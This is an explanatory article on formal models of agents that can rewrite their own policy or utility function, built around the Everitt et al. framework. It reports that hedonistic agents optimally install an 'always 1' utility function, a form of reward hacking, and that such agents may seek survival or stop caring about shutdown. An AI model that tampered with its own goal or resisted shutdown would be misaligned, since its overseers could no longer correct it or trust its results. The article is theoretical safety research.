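# Formal models of agents that can choose or rewrite their own policy and utility function

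## What does the standard model of an agent leave out when the agent can change itself?

A self-modifying agent can take actions that change the program that selects its later actions, or the goal that program serves. The theory of such agents grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems that act, observe the results and try to collect as much reward as possible over time. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning rules out self-modification because it assumes that an agent's actions affect only the outside world and cannot change its own code.

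Over the past two decades, a small group of theorists has developed models that drop this restriction. They are partly motivated by the worry that a clever machine might swap its goal for something easier to achieve. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out that a machine with versatile arms and fingers could in principle get at its own source code. Another motive is the hope that an agent able to rewrite itself might get much better at its task. The new models modify the standard one, so the standard model has to be described first.

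### The agent-environment loop

A robot vacuum cleaner in a flat is an example of the standard model. Every second, its software sends one of four commands: go forward, turn left, turn right or tip out the bag. The sensors then report whether the robot bumped into something, how full the battery is and how much dirt went into the bag during that second, and the software picks the next command. The command is the action, the sensor report is the percept, and nothing else passes between the software and its environment.

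Formally, time runs in steps $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ At step $t$ the agent picks an action $a_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{E}$. The history up to time $t$ is the full record

$$h_{1:t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_t e_t,$$

and $h_{<t}$ stands for the record just before step $t$. Simpler textbook models let the next percept depend only on the present state of the world and the latest action. The version that matters here, general reinforcement learning, lets it depend on everything that has happened so far.

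A policy is a rule that maps every possible history to an action, $\pi : (\mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{E})^* \to \mathcal{A}$, where the star means "any finite sequence of". For anything that could happen to the vacuum cleaner, the policy specifies the next command. In some papers, the policy returns a probability distribution over actions instead, so that the agent can randomise.

The agent also needs a belief, $\rho$, about what its actions will lead to. This belief is a probability distribution over the next percept, given the history and the action just taken. The true environment, which the agent does not know, is the same type of mathematical object, and *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) uses a single definition for both the environment and the agent's subjective model of it. A policy and a belief together give a probability to every possible course of events, which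 is the product of the probabilities of each action under $\pi$ and each percept under $\rho$.

A utility function $u$ assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary reward is a special case in which each percept splits into an observation and a reward, $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, and the utility at step $t$ is $r_t$. A general utility function can also depend on the agent's actions. For example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt can earn high reward by emptying its bag and collecting the same dirt again. A utility function can assign zero to such histories because they include the action of emptying the bag.

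Utility now usually counts for more than utility later. Utility $k$ steps ahead gets the weight $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define an effective horizon as the number of steps beyond which the remaining weight falls below some tolerance. If the tolerance is one per cent of the total weight, the effective horizon is 44 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

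All of this comes together in the value function, the expected discounted sum of future utility. It has two halves. $Q^\pi$ gives the value of taking a particular action now and following $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^\pi$ gives the value of following $\pi$ from now on:

$$Q^\pi(h_{<t}\, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{e_t}\big[\, u(h_{1:t}) + \gamma\, V^\pi(h_{1:t}) \;\big|\; h_{<t}\, a_t \,\big]$$

$$V^\pi(h_{<t}) = Q^\pi\big(h_{<t}\, \pi(h_{<t})\big)$$

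The value of turning left is the robot's expected score right after the turn, plus $\gamma$ times the value of its next situation, averaged over the percepts it might receive. An optimal policy attains the highest possible value after every history.

The value of turning left now depends on what the robot will do next, and the recursion in these two lines assumes that it will follow the same policy $\pi$ at every later step. This assumption is harmless for a vacuum cleaner that cannot change its software. But if something replaces the software halfway through, the computed value is a forecast for a policy the robot no longer follows.

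### AIXI, the ideal case

The recursion works for any belief, and says nothing about which belief a good agent should start with. Marcus Hutter's answer is AIXI, an idealised agent that starts out considering every environment a computer program could produce. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the simplest version into one line, for an agent that lives for $m$ steps and has reached step $k$. It is easier to follow in two. The first gives a weight to every complete history,

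$$W(h_{1:m}) = \sum_{q \text{ fits } h_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)},$$

and the second uses these weights to choose the action:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \; \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \; \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \; W(h_{1:m})\,\big(r_k + \dots + r_m\big)$$

Each $q$ is a program that could be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A program fits a history if, given the actions in that history, it would produce exactly the same percepts. Every extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simple explanations dominate. AIXI learns by discarding the programs that the history contradicts. It plans through the alternating maxima and sums, which choose the best action, average over the possible responses, and choose the best action again, until the end of the agent's life. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent gets a higher expected reward than AIXI when the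 average runs over all environments with these weights, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every one. Nobody can run AIXI. For the finite-lifetime version, the most that a program can do is produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, and Hutter calls AIXI more a definition than an algorithm. Theorists of self-modification still like to start from it because its prediction and planning are already perfect, so any problem that appears must have another source.

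### An agent outside its world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist". Its actions adapt to what it perceives, but its policy stays fixed, and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating him. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the same comparison and contrast the player with an agent who lives inside the world she acts on. She is made of the same pieces as the rest of that world, so she has to think about changes to herself.

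Each later "max" in AIXI's formula is the same maximisation that picks today's action, so AIXI plans as if it will go on maximising this sum for the rest of its life. Within the formula, no action in $\mathcal{A}$ and no program $q$ can make that false. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and asked whether it would improve itself. He answered "likely yes", because improvement helps to increase reward. That may well be right about the robot, but it is an informal guess, and the formula can't be used to check it because it has no term for a better or worse AIXI.

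Damage is a less clear-cut case. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and harms its computer system. The standard model can represent some kinds of damage quite well. A broken wheel, for example, is an environment in which "forward" has stopped doing anything. The model can even represent death, to a degree. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one, and the shortfall can be read as the chance that the interaction ends. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this reading with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each use of it has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive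 steps, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so a standard value maximiser prefers the safe action.

That looks like self-preservation, and it follows directly from the ordinary value function. Still, Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. Death is also easier to model than other damage, because no agent remains to describe afterwards. The model cannot represent the rover that keeps driving with a faulty computer and chooses its actions by a rule nobody intended.

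The standard model also leaves out the time and memory an agent needs to compute its actions. Step $t+1$ begins once the agent has delivered $a_t$, however long that took, and neither half of the value function contains a term for computing time or memory. Perhaps the most common reason to rewrite a program is to make it faster without changing its answers. In the standard model, the slow and fast programs are the same policy because they map the same histories to the same actions, so the rewrite makes no difference.

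AIXI's hypotheses are, roughly, the environments that a computer program could generate, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI therefore falls outside the class that AIXI considers. A world whose own physics computes AIXI is excluded for the same reason, so AIXI cannot consider even the remote possibility that the world is running it. This is a serious gap because Bayesian agents of this kind typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes.

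### Learning is not self-modification

Agents in the standard model change their behaviour as they learn, but they do not change their policy in the sense that matters here, as the following case illustrates.

Q-learning, one of the best-known algorithms in the field, keeps a table with one number for every pair of a state and an action: its current estimate of the discounted reward that follows. After each step it corrects one entry,

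$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward that came back, $s'$ is the state that followed and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the vacuum cleaner starts with zeros everywhere and $\alpha = 0.5$. In the hallway it happens to turn left and collects a reward of 1. The entry for "hallway, left" rises from 0 to 0.5, and from then on the robot favours turning left in the hallway, where before it had no preference.

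A new copy of the software, given the first robot's history, would make the same corrections, arrive at the same table and favour the same command. The table only summarises the history. Since it was first switched on, the robot has followed a single function from histories to actions (or to probabilities of actions, if it sometimes experiments at random). Everitt and colleagues make this point in passing about Q-learning and the closely related SARSA, where the map from states to actions changes while the policy stays the same.

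The confusion is partly about the word "policy". Practitioners often use it for the current table and say that the policy improves, which is a legitimate usage but different from the one here. However powerful the learning is, the algorithm can stay fixed. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, uses its entire history to predict how much reward each action will bring, then takes the action with the best prediction, except for a small share of random moves. They prove that it becomes arbitrarily close to optimal, given suitable settings and a predictor rich enough to represent the truth about the agent's own returns. Its algorithm is a loop of sixteen lines of pseudocode, none of which ever changes.

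Now consider a vacuum cleaner that can also write to its own disk. At step 500, it replaces the file that holds its Q-learning code with a single instruction to turn right, whatever the sensors report. If the factory test is repeated at step 600, a fresh copy given the same history would turn left in the hallway, while the actual robot turns right. The original rule still has a definite output for this history, but it no longer controls the wheels.

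One can reasonably reply that the policy hasn't changed here either. If the history records the write command, then "run the original code until it overwrites itself, and after that run whatever it wrote" is also a fixed function from histories to actions. The line between learning and self-modification therefore depends partly on which rule one writes down as $\pi$. The distinction is still useful for planning. An agent that ranks its actions by the standard recursion has to use some particular rule as $\pi$, and if it uses the code it is running now, it will misjudge every step after the overwrite. Learning never causes this mistake, because the rule already includes it. The reply fails if a rock or a technician makes the edit and no percept reveals it, because then no function of the history describes what the robot does next.

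Theorists have modeled self-modification in three ways. Everitt and colleagues include it in the agent's action, one part of which affects the world while the other selects the policy or utility function for the next step. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring place it in the environment, which can alter the agent's code. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

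## How can an action name the agent's next policy?

Everitt and colleagues keep most of the standard model, but let part of each action name the policy that will choose the next action. The agent can modify itself only by choosing this name.

### The definition, step by step

A policy self-modification model has four ingredients, $(\check{\mathcal{A}}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{P}, \iota)$. The set $\check{\mathcal{A}}$ contains finitely many world actions, such as "turn left", and $\mathcal{E}$ contains the percepts, as before. $\mathcal{P}$ is a non-empty set of names, which can be numbers, labels or program texts. An action is any pair of a world action and a name, so

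$$\mathcal{A} = \check{\mathcal{A}} \times \mathcal{P}.$$

A policy is still a function from histories to actions, and $\Pi$ is the set of all such functions. Finally, the interpretation map $\iota : \mathcal{P} \to \Pi$ assigns a policy to every name. If the names are program texts, $\iota$ is the interpreter that runs them.

The first three steps go as follows, with $\epsilon$ for the empty history:

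$$a_1 = \pi_1(\epsilon) = (\check a_1, p_2), \qquad \pi_2 = \iota(p_2)$$

$$a_2 = \pi_2(a_1 e_1) = (\check a_2, p_3), \qquad \pi_3 = \iota(p_3)$$

$$a_3 = \pi_3(a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2) = (\check a_3, p_4), \qquad \pi_4 = \iota(p_4)$$

Suppose the vacuum cleaner has three programs on its disk. C cleans the flat, H drives home to the charging dock, and R returns "turn right, R" after every history. The vacuum cleaner starts with C.

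| Step | Policy in charge | History so far | Action | Percept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\pi_1 = \iota(\text{C})$ | empty | (forward, H) | bump |
| 2 | $\pi_2 = \iota(\text{H})$ | (forward, H), bump | (left, R) | no bump |
| 3 | $\pi_3 = \iota(\text{R})$ | (forward, H), bump, (left, R), no bump | (right, R) | no bump |

The initial policy, C, chooses only the first action. C also has an output for every later history, but it would control the wheels at step 2 only if the first action had named it. The robot selects H before it learns of the bump, because $p_2$ is part of $a_1$ and $e_1$ comes afterwards. H then receives the whole history, including the bump, and can react to it.

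The agent names a policy at every step, and it keeps its present one by naming it again. On an ordinary computer, by contrast, a program stays in place until something overwrites it. Everitt and colleagues call a policy non-modifying if it selects itself after every history, as R does. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains a single name and the agent starts with the policy of that name, it can never change policy, and the model reduces to the standard one. An agent whose initial policy has no name must change its policy at the first step.

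When names are program texts, a non-modifying policy is a program that outputs its own text as part of every action. Kleene's recursion theorem, from computability theory, guarantees that such a program exists for any behaviour a program can produce. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, identify each agent with the number of a program and write $\varphi_p$ for the function that program $p$ computes. The theorem states that for every computable function $f$ that maps each program number to a program number, some number $e$ satisfies $\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}$. For each number $n$, let $f(n)$ be a program that computes the desired world action and returns it together with the name $n$. By the theorem, some program $e$ has the same outputs as $f(e)$, so it takes the desired world actions and always names itself.

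When an action names the next policy, a slow program and its faster equivalent also count as different policies, whereas the standard model treats them as one. If each program names itself as the next policy, the slow one returns (left, slow) where the fast one returns (left, fast), although the robot drives around the flat in exactly the same way under both.

### Why there are always more policies than names

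Actions use names because there are too many policies for an action to contain the next policy itself.

Suppose there are finitely many names, $n$ in total, and two world actions, left and right. After the empty history, a policy can return either world action with any of the $n$ names, so there are $2n$ possible first actions. Policies with different first actions are different policies, so there are at least $2n$ policies, and at least $n$ of them have no name. Adding $n$ more names doesn't solve the problem, because $2n$ names allow $4n$ possible first actions and therefore at least $4n$ policies.

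Policies outnumber names by much more once later histories are counted. With three names, two world actions and two percepts, the agent has 6 possible actions, and there are 12 histories of length one. A policy picks an action after the empty history and after each of these 12, so there are $6^{13}$, or about 13 billion, different policies for the first two steps alone.

This doubling argument fails for infinite sets, where $2n$ and $n$ can be the same size. Everitt and colleagues use a more general argument. Suppose every policy could serve as its own name, so that $\mathcal{P} = \Pi$. If there are at least two world actions, then

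$$|\Pi| = \big|\check{\mathcal{A}} \times \Pi\big|^{\,|(\check{\mathcal{A}} \times \Pi \times \mathcal{E})^*|} \;\geq\; 2^{|\Pi|} \;>\; |\Pi|.$$

The equality holds because policies are functions from histories to actions. The middle inequality holds because any policy can appear in a history as a chosen successor, so there are at least as many histories as policies, and a policy has at least two actions to choose from after each history. The last inequality is Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than elements. Since $\Pi$ cannot be larger than itself, $\mathcal{P} = \Pi$ is impossible. By the same argument, there are at least $2^{|\mathcal{P}|}$ policies for any set of names $\mathcal{P}$.

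We can also construct a policy that has no name. Let $d$ be a policy that, for any name $p$, responds to a first action naming $p$ by taking a different world action at step 2 from the one $\iota(p)$ would take after the same history. If $d$ had a name $q$, then after a first action naming $q$, it would have to take a different world action from the one it takes, which is impossible.

If the interpreter always halts, $d$ is easy to compute by running the program that the first action named and then choosing a different action. A computable interpreter that always halts therefore leaves at least one computable policy without a name. This conclusion doesn't apply to ordinary programming languages because some of their programs run forever, and Moser and colleagues accordingly allow $\varphi_p(x)$ to have no value. Everitt and colleagues suggest all binary strings as a natural choice of names,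 with a program interpreter for $\iota$. Strictly, their definition then needs an extra rule because $\iota$ must give every name a complete policy. The rule could be a default action for programs that never return one, though no algorithm can tell in general when it applies.

It could be a serious problem if the best policy had no name. Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy if the belief and the utility function do not depend on the agent's modifications. They take the best policy of the corresponding standard model, in which the agent has only world actions, and introduce a new name $p^*$ for a policy that takes the same world actions and always selects $p^*$ again. Adding the name creates new possible histories, so the older policies need outputs for histories that contain $p^*$, but the proof works with any outputs. Infinitely many names also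 give the agent infinitely many actions, and an infinite set of actions need not contain a best one. The same construction solves this problem because the standard model has finitely many actions.

### Two ways to forecast the agent's own actions

If an action can replace the policy, the probability of a history depends on which policy we use for the action probabilities. Everitt and colleagues consider two choices and define a probability measure over histories for each.

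Let $\pi(a \mid h)$ be 1 if $\pi(h) = a$ and 0 otherwise. The realistic measure takes each action from the policy in force at that step:

$$\rho_{\text{re}}^{\pi_1}(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \pi_t(a_t \mid h_{<t}).$$

The ignorant measure takes every action from the initial policy, whatever the earlier actions selected:

$$\rho_{\text{ig}}^{\pi_1}(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \pi_1(a_t \mid h_{<t}).$$

Both take the probability of each percept from the same belief, $\rho(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$.

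Suppose driving forward picks up dirt with probability 0.6 at each step, and turning right does so with probability 0.1. The robot starts with a program F that always drives forward. At the first step F names R, the program that turns right forever, and at every later step it would name F. The realistic probability of collecting dirt at both of the first two steps is $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$. The ignorant probability is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, because it is calculated as if F also chose the second action. From the second step on, the ignorant forecast of the dirt collected is six times the realistic one.

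Both calculations use the same correct odds for dirt in the flat, so the error lies in the forecast of the agent's own actions. Under the ignorant measure, the agent names R at step 1 and then takes F's action at step 2, which cannot happen when F names R. The word "ignorant" describes the calculation more than the agent's knowledge. As Everitt and colleagues note, an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still rank its options by an ignorant value function. Their three value functions differ in whether they account for the successor's behaviour and in whether they use the present or the future utility function.

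### What modification-independence means physically

Let $\check h$ be the history $h$ with all policy names deleted, leaving only world actions and percepts. A function $f$ is modification-independent if $f(h) = f(h')$ whenever $\check h = \check h'$. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's belief and utility function are both modification-independent.

Under the agent's belief, the next percept therefore depends on what the agent has done in the world, not on which program chose to do it. Two robots that have made the same movements and received the same sensor reports must expect the same next report after the same next movement, even if one has rewritten itself fifty times. Modifications can still have large effects on the environment, but only through the new policy's later actions in the world.

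Everitt and colleagues call modification independence mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. It fails for the vacuum cleaner in the running example, because the sensor report includes the battery level and a program that computes more drains the battery faster. A rewrite might also overheat the processor, or show up in a log that the manufacturer reads before deciding whether to recall the robot. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) applies the model to agents that make small mistakes and explicitly extends the assumption to the correct belief, which gives the true probabilities. The extension matters because an agent can hold a modification-independent belief in a world where that belief is false.

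*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes a similar assumption for language-model agents that revise their own harness, the prompts and code that surround the model. It measures the performance of every version of the agent on user tasks drawn from the same distribution. This assumption would fail if users gave harder tasks to a better agent, and the paper separately analyzes task distributions that respond to the agent.

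A utility function is modification-independent if the score it gives a history does not depend on whether the agent modified itself. Everitt and colleagues argue against penalising all self-modification to prevent dangerous rewrites. They note that some modifications are useful, such as one that saves computing time and leaves behaviour essentially the same, and that it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only the useful ones. Their safety theorem also implies that a perfect planner with the realistic value function needs no such penalty.

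That is a good reason for a theorist to leave the penalty out, but people sometimes care about the modification itself. A hospital that certified one version of a diagnostic program may count an unapproved rewrite as a failure even if no diagnosis changes. A modification-independent utility function cannot express that preference.

Policies can depend on the names in the history, because the assumption does not cover policies. For example, a policy can return control to C ten steps after C last selected another program.

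### Hibbard's self-modifying policy functions

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already defined a similar agent without using names. His self-modifying policy functions have the form $\pi : H \to A \times \Pi$, where $A$ contains ordinary actions and $H$ contains histories of actions and observations only. Given a history, such a function returns an action $a'$ and the policy function $\pi'$ that the agent will use next. Its value is

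$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', h a') \quad \text{where } \langle a', \pi' \rangle = \pi(h),$$

$$v(\pi, h a) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid h a)\, v(\pi, h a o).$$

The recursion continues with $\pi'$, so it accounts for the successor's real behaviour, as the realistic measure does. The agent $\pi^*$ picks the pair of action and successor with the highest value.

Hibbard leaves open whether a set of programs or something else defines $\Pi$, as long as $\pi^*$ belongs to it. This condition is substantial because the definition of $\pi^*$ involves a search through $\Pi$, which must already contain $\pi^*$, and does not show that such a policy exists. The proof that one can always add a name for an optimal policy fills this gap in the later model.

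His histories do not record modifications, so neither the belief nor the utility function can depend on them, and modification-independence is built into the notation. Leaving modifications out also weakens the size argument. With finitely many actions and observations, there are only countably many histories, so a set $\Pi$ as large as the real numbers is exactly as large as the set of functions from $H$ to $A \times \Pi$. Names are still useful because standard set theory does not allow a function to be one of its own outputs, whereas a program can output its own text. However, there are only countably many program texts, so most policies would still have no name.

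The other difference is in how the agent breaks ties. Hibbard's agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, so if several choices share the highest value and at least one of them keeps $\pi^*$, the agent keeps $\pi^*$. He finds it unreasonable to spend effort on a modification that brings no improvement. The two equations contain no term for effort, however, so the convention stands in for one. The Gödel machine similarly requires strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop the convention and allow ties to break either way, so their safety theorem has to cover agents that switch policies for no reason.

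Hibbard uses the convention to prove that his agent never modifies itself. He also assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program. The environment therefore cannot replace the program or make the agent's observations depend on it.

### Perfect and costless control

The agent in this model has far more control over itself than any real machine, because it can pair any world action with any name at any step. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code. A real robot would need many movements to do that and could not do much else in the meantime. In the model, the robot can install a new policy while it walks across the room, and the change always succeeds and takes effect one step later.

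The model also omits the work of producing the new policy, which already exists under a name. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* treats writing a modification as a task for the current agent, which receives material about past failures and tries to generate a change. Some runs fail, and only a valid output yields a candidate for testing. A real modification also usually changes only one component. *Embedded Agency* describes agents as physical systems whose modifiable parts can conflict, so a new planner might conflict with an old memory system. The formal agent replaces its whole policy at once. A policy with such a conflict is just another element of $\Pi$, and the agent knows in advance how that policy will behave.

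Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's abilities. They argue that if an agent that can make any change makes no harmful one, the result should also hold for agents with fewer options. Tětek and colleagues add that a limited ability to self-modify may come close to an unlimited one given enough time.

This argument works for the range of available changes but not for the agent's knowledge of their effects. The agent knows the map $\iota$ exactly, so for every name it knows what the policy would do after every possible history. An agent that is wrong about what some names do has just as many options, but it could install a harmful policy by mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and propose, as an important next step, that the agent should have to learn the consequences of its self-modifications. Moser and colleagues make the related point that this theory takes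 the evaluation of outcomes as given, and they ask whether any procedure that always halts could carry out the evaluation.

Selecting a new policy takes no time or energy and carries no utility penalty. Computing time still doesn't count either, so the agent has no reason to make itself faster, even though allowing such speed-ups was one reason for not penalizing modifications.

Finally, the model assumes that only the agent can change its policy. The name $p_{t+1}$ comes only from the agent's own action, so the model can't represent a technician installing an update or a virus overwriting the code. The Mars rover that damages its computer on a rock fits only loosely, because the model has to treat the damage as a successor policy that the rover selected. Tětek and colleagues doubt that one can even define self-modification for an agent with no clear boundary between itself and its environment.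 Everitt and colleagues also exclude the case in which the agent's creator changes its utility function back, and they refer readers to Orseau and Ring for environments that can alter the agent.

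## What changes when an action replaces the agent's utility function?

An agent can also change its later behaviour by changing its goal. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that submits its moves as lines of text and earns rewards for legal moves and won games. Because of a bug, the text interface also accepts a command that replaces the program's utility function with the constant 1. After that command, every position, even a lost one, counts as a perfect result.

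### Choosing a goal instead of a policy

The formal model needs only a small change from the one for policies. The agent now pairs each world action with a utility function instead of a policy name. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be a set of utility functions, each of which maps world histories, with all modifications left out, to numbers between 0 and 1. Then

$$\mathcal{A} = \check{\mathcal{A}} \times \mathcal{U}, \qquad a_t = (\check a_t, u_{t+1}), \qquad \pi_{t+1}(h) = \arg\max_a Q^*_{u_{t+1}}(ha),$$

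where $Q^*_u(ha)$ is the highest value, judged by $u$, that the agent can reach after history $h$ and action $a$. The agent picks its next goal, and its next policy is whatever is optimal for that goal. It keeps its present goal by choosing $u_{t+1} = u_t$.

Suppose $u_R$ equals 1 whenever the latest command was "turn right" and 0 otherwise. If the vacuum cleaner takes the action (forward, $u_R$), it drives forward once and then turns right for as long as $u_R$ remains its utility function. It moves exactly as it would after naming R, the program that always turns right.

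Unlike policies, utility functions do not need names in this model. A utility function takes only world actions and percepts as input, so adding functions to $\mathcal{U}$ does not add to the possible inputs. An action can therefore contain the function itself, and $\mathcal{U}$ can contain every function of this type.

An agent that chooses goals might seem to have less freedom than one that chooses policies. But for any world policy $\pi$, which maps world histories to world actions, we can define

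$$u^{\pi}(\check h_{1:t}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \check a_t = \pi(\check h_{<t}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Following $\pi$ earns 1 at every step, the most any policy can earn. A single departure from $\pi$ loses a full point, and later steps can't make up for it because none of them earns more than 1. So $\pi$ is the only optimal world policy for $u^\pi$. Everitt and colleagues make the claim for the standard case without further self-modification, since a successor that could modify itself might replace $u^\pi$ too. The construction also shows that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, so a guarantee that the successor will maximise one doesn't restrict what it does.

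A utility function may not specify a single policy, as a name does, because many policies can be optimal for it. Every policy is optimal for a utility function that always equals 1, so the model doesn't determine how the chess program plays after the change.

Apart from such ties, choosing a utility function amounts to naming a policy indirectly. But the agent can also use the new function to score the future, which it cannot do with a policy name.

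### Whose utility, and whose policy?

A planning agent needs a utility function to score future steps and a forecast of which policy will choose its later actions. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions that combine these differently. In the formulas, $t$ is the step at which the agent plans and $k \ge t$ is the step it is scoring. As before, $V$ is the $Q$-value of the action that the policy in the superscript takes next.

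Hedonistic:

$$Q^{\text{he},\pi}(h_{<k}\,a_k) = \mathbb{E}_{e_k}\big[\,u_{k+1}(\check h_{1:k}) + \gamma\, V^{\text{he},\pi}(h_{1:k})\,\big]$$

Ignorant:

$$Q_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h_{<k}\,a_k) = \mathbb{E}_{e_k}\big[\,u_t(\check h_{1:k}) + \gamma\, V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h_{1:k})\,\big]$$

Realistic:

$$Q_t^{\text{re}}(h_{<k}\,a_k) = \mathbb{E}_{e_k}\big[\,u_t(\check h_{1:k}) + \gamma\, V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{k+1}}(h_{1:k})\,\big]$$

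The hedonistic agent scores each step with $u_{k+1}$, the utility function it chose at that step. The ignorant agent scores every step with its present function $u_t$ and expects its present policy $\pi$ to make all the later choices. The realistic agent also uses $u_t$, but it calculates future value using $\pi_{k+1}$, the policy that action $a_k$ selects. The realistic value is an expectation under the realistic measure, while the other two use the ignorant measure.

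| | Forecast uses the present policy | Forecast uses the successor policy |
|---|---|---|
| Present utility scores the future | Ignorant | Realistic |
| Future utility scores the future | Hedonistic | Variant of hedonistic |

The hedonistic formula has an odd feature. It doesn't contain $u_t$, the utility function in force when the agent decides, unless the agent chooses that function again. We can therefore also describe the hedonistic agent as an ordinary agent with one fixed utility function,

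$$\hat u(h_{1:k}) = u_{k+1}(\check h_{1:k}),$$

which gives each history whatever score the newly installed function gives it. On this description the agent never changes its goal at all. Its goal was always to get a high number, and installing the constant 1 is an effective way to get one. The function $\hat u$ depends on the modifications in the history, so it is not modification-independent, even though every function in $\mathcal{U}$ is.

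### Working, resting and "always 1"

For example, suppose an agent can work or rest at each step. Working succeeds with probability 0.5, a success is worth 1, and resting is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an expected score of $x$ at every step adds up to $x + 0.9x + 0.81x + \dots = 10x$.

The agent works at the first step whether it keeps its utility function or replaces it with "always 1". Under its current policy, it would keep working after that, but if it replaces the function, its successor rests. The example assumes that the successor rests, because "always 1" makes all policies equally good.

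All three agents value keeping the function at $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. The hedonistic agent values replacing it at 10, because the new function, "always 1", scores every step, including the present one. The ignorant agent values replacing it at 5, because it expects to keep working and scores that work by the original function. The realistic agent values replacing it at 0.5, the expected score of the first step, because its successor earns nothing by the original function.

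Suppose the agent has a third option, which is to install a utility function that assigns 1 to working, whether or not the work succeeds.

| Choice at the first step | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and keep the original function | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Work and install "always 1" | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Work and install "1 for working" | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The realistic agent does not penalize a change of utility function in itself. It assigns a lower value to "always 1" because the successor would rest, and it is indifferent to adopting "1 for working" because the successor would do the same job. A hedonistic agent that happened to install "1 for working" would also stay as useful as before, but it values both replacements at 10, so it has no reason to prefer the harmless one.

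The hedonistic agent gains more from replacing its utility function when its work is less likely to succeed. If working succeeds with probability $p$, keeping the original function is worth $10p$ and replacing it with "always 1" is worth 10, so the gain is $10(1-p)$, which is zero only when success is certain.

### Why two of the value functions are unsafe

Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic result holds in general. If the constant function 1 is available, a policy that installs it at every step is optimal for the hedonistic value function after every history, whatever world actions the policy takes. The proof is that utility is at most 1 at each step, so no policy can have a value above $1/(1-\gamma)$, and this policy reaches that bound. The theorem also holds for the variant that forecasts with the successor policy, because the constant function assigns utility 1 to whatever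 the successor does.

The theorem about ignorant agents compares two policies that are identical except that, after one particular history, they select different successors. If the belief, the utility function and all the policies do not depend on past modifications, both policies have the same ignorant value, because both lead to the same world history and the calculation from there uses the same later actions, percept probabilities and scores. An optimal ignorant policy may therefore modify itself at any step or remain unchanged. The condition on policies excludes any that react to the modification itself, such as one that rests whenever "always 1" appears in the history.

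This indifference can greatly lower the agent's expected score by its original function. Suppose the ignorant agent in the example tosses a fair coin at each step to decide between its original function and "always 1", and never goes back after a replacement. Let $v$ be its real expected score by the original function. It expects to score 0.5 now, and with probability one half it is in the same position at the next step, so $v = 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times v$. This gives $v \approx 0.91$, although the agent's own calculation gives 5. If it broke ties in favour of its present self, as Hibbard's agent does, its real expected score would be 5.

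It is less clear what a hedonistic agent does after the change. Everitt and colleagues describe a worst case in which it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and a milder one in which it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave the exact conditions open, but the outcome seems to depend largely on how the agent scores the time after a shutdown. If "always 1" covers those steps too, the agent scores being off as highly as being on. If the scores stop at shutdown, the agent loses everything it still expects, which is 10 in the example.

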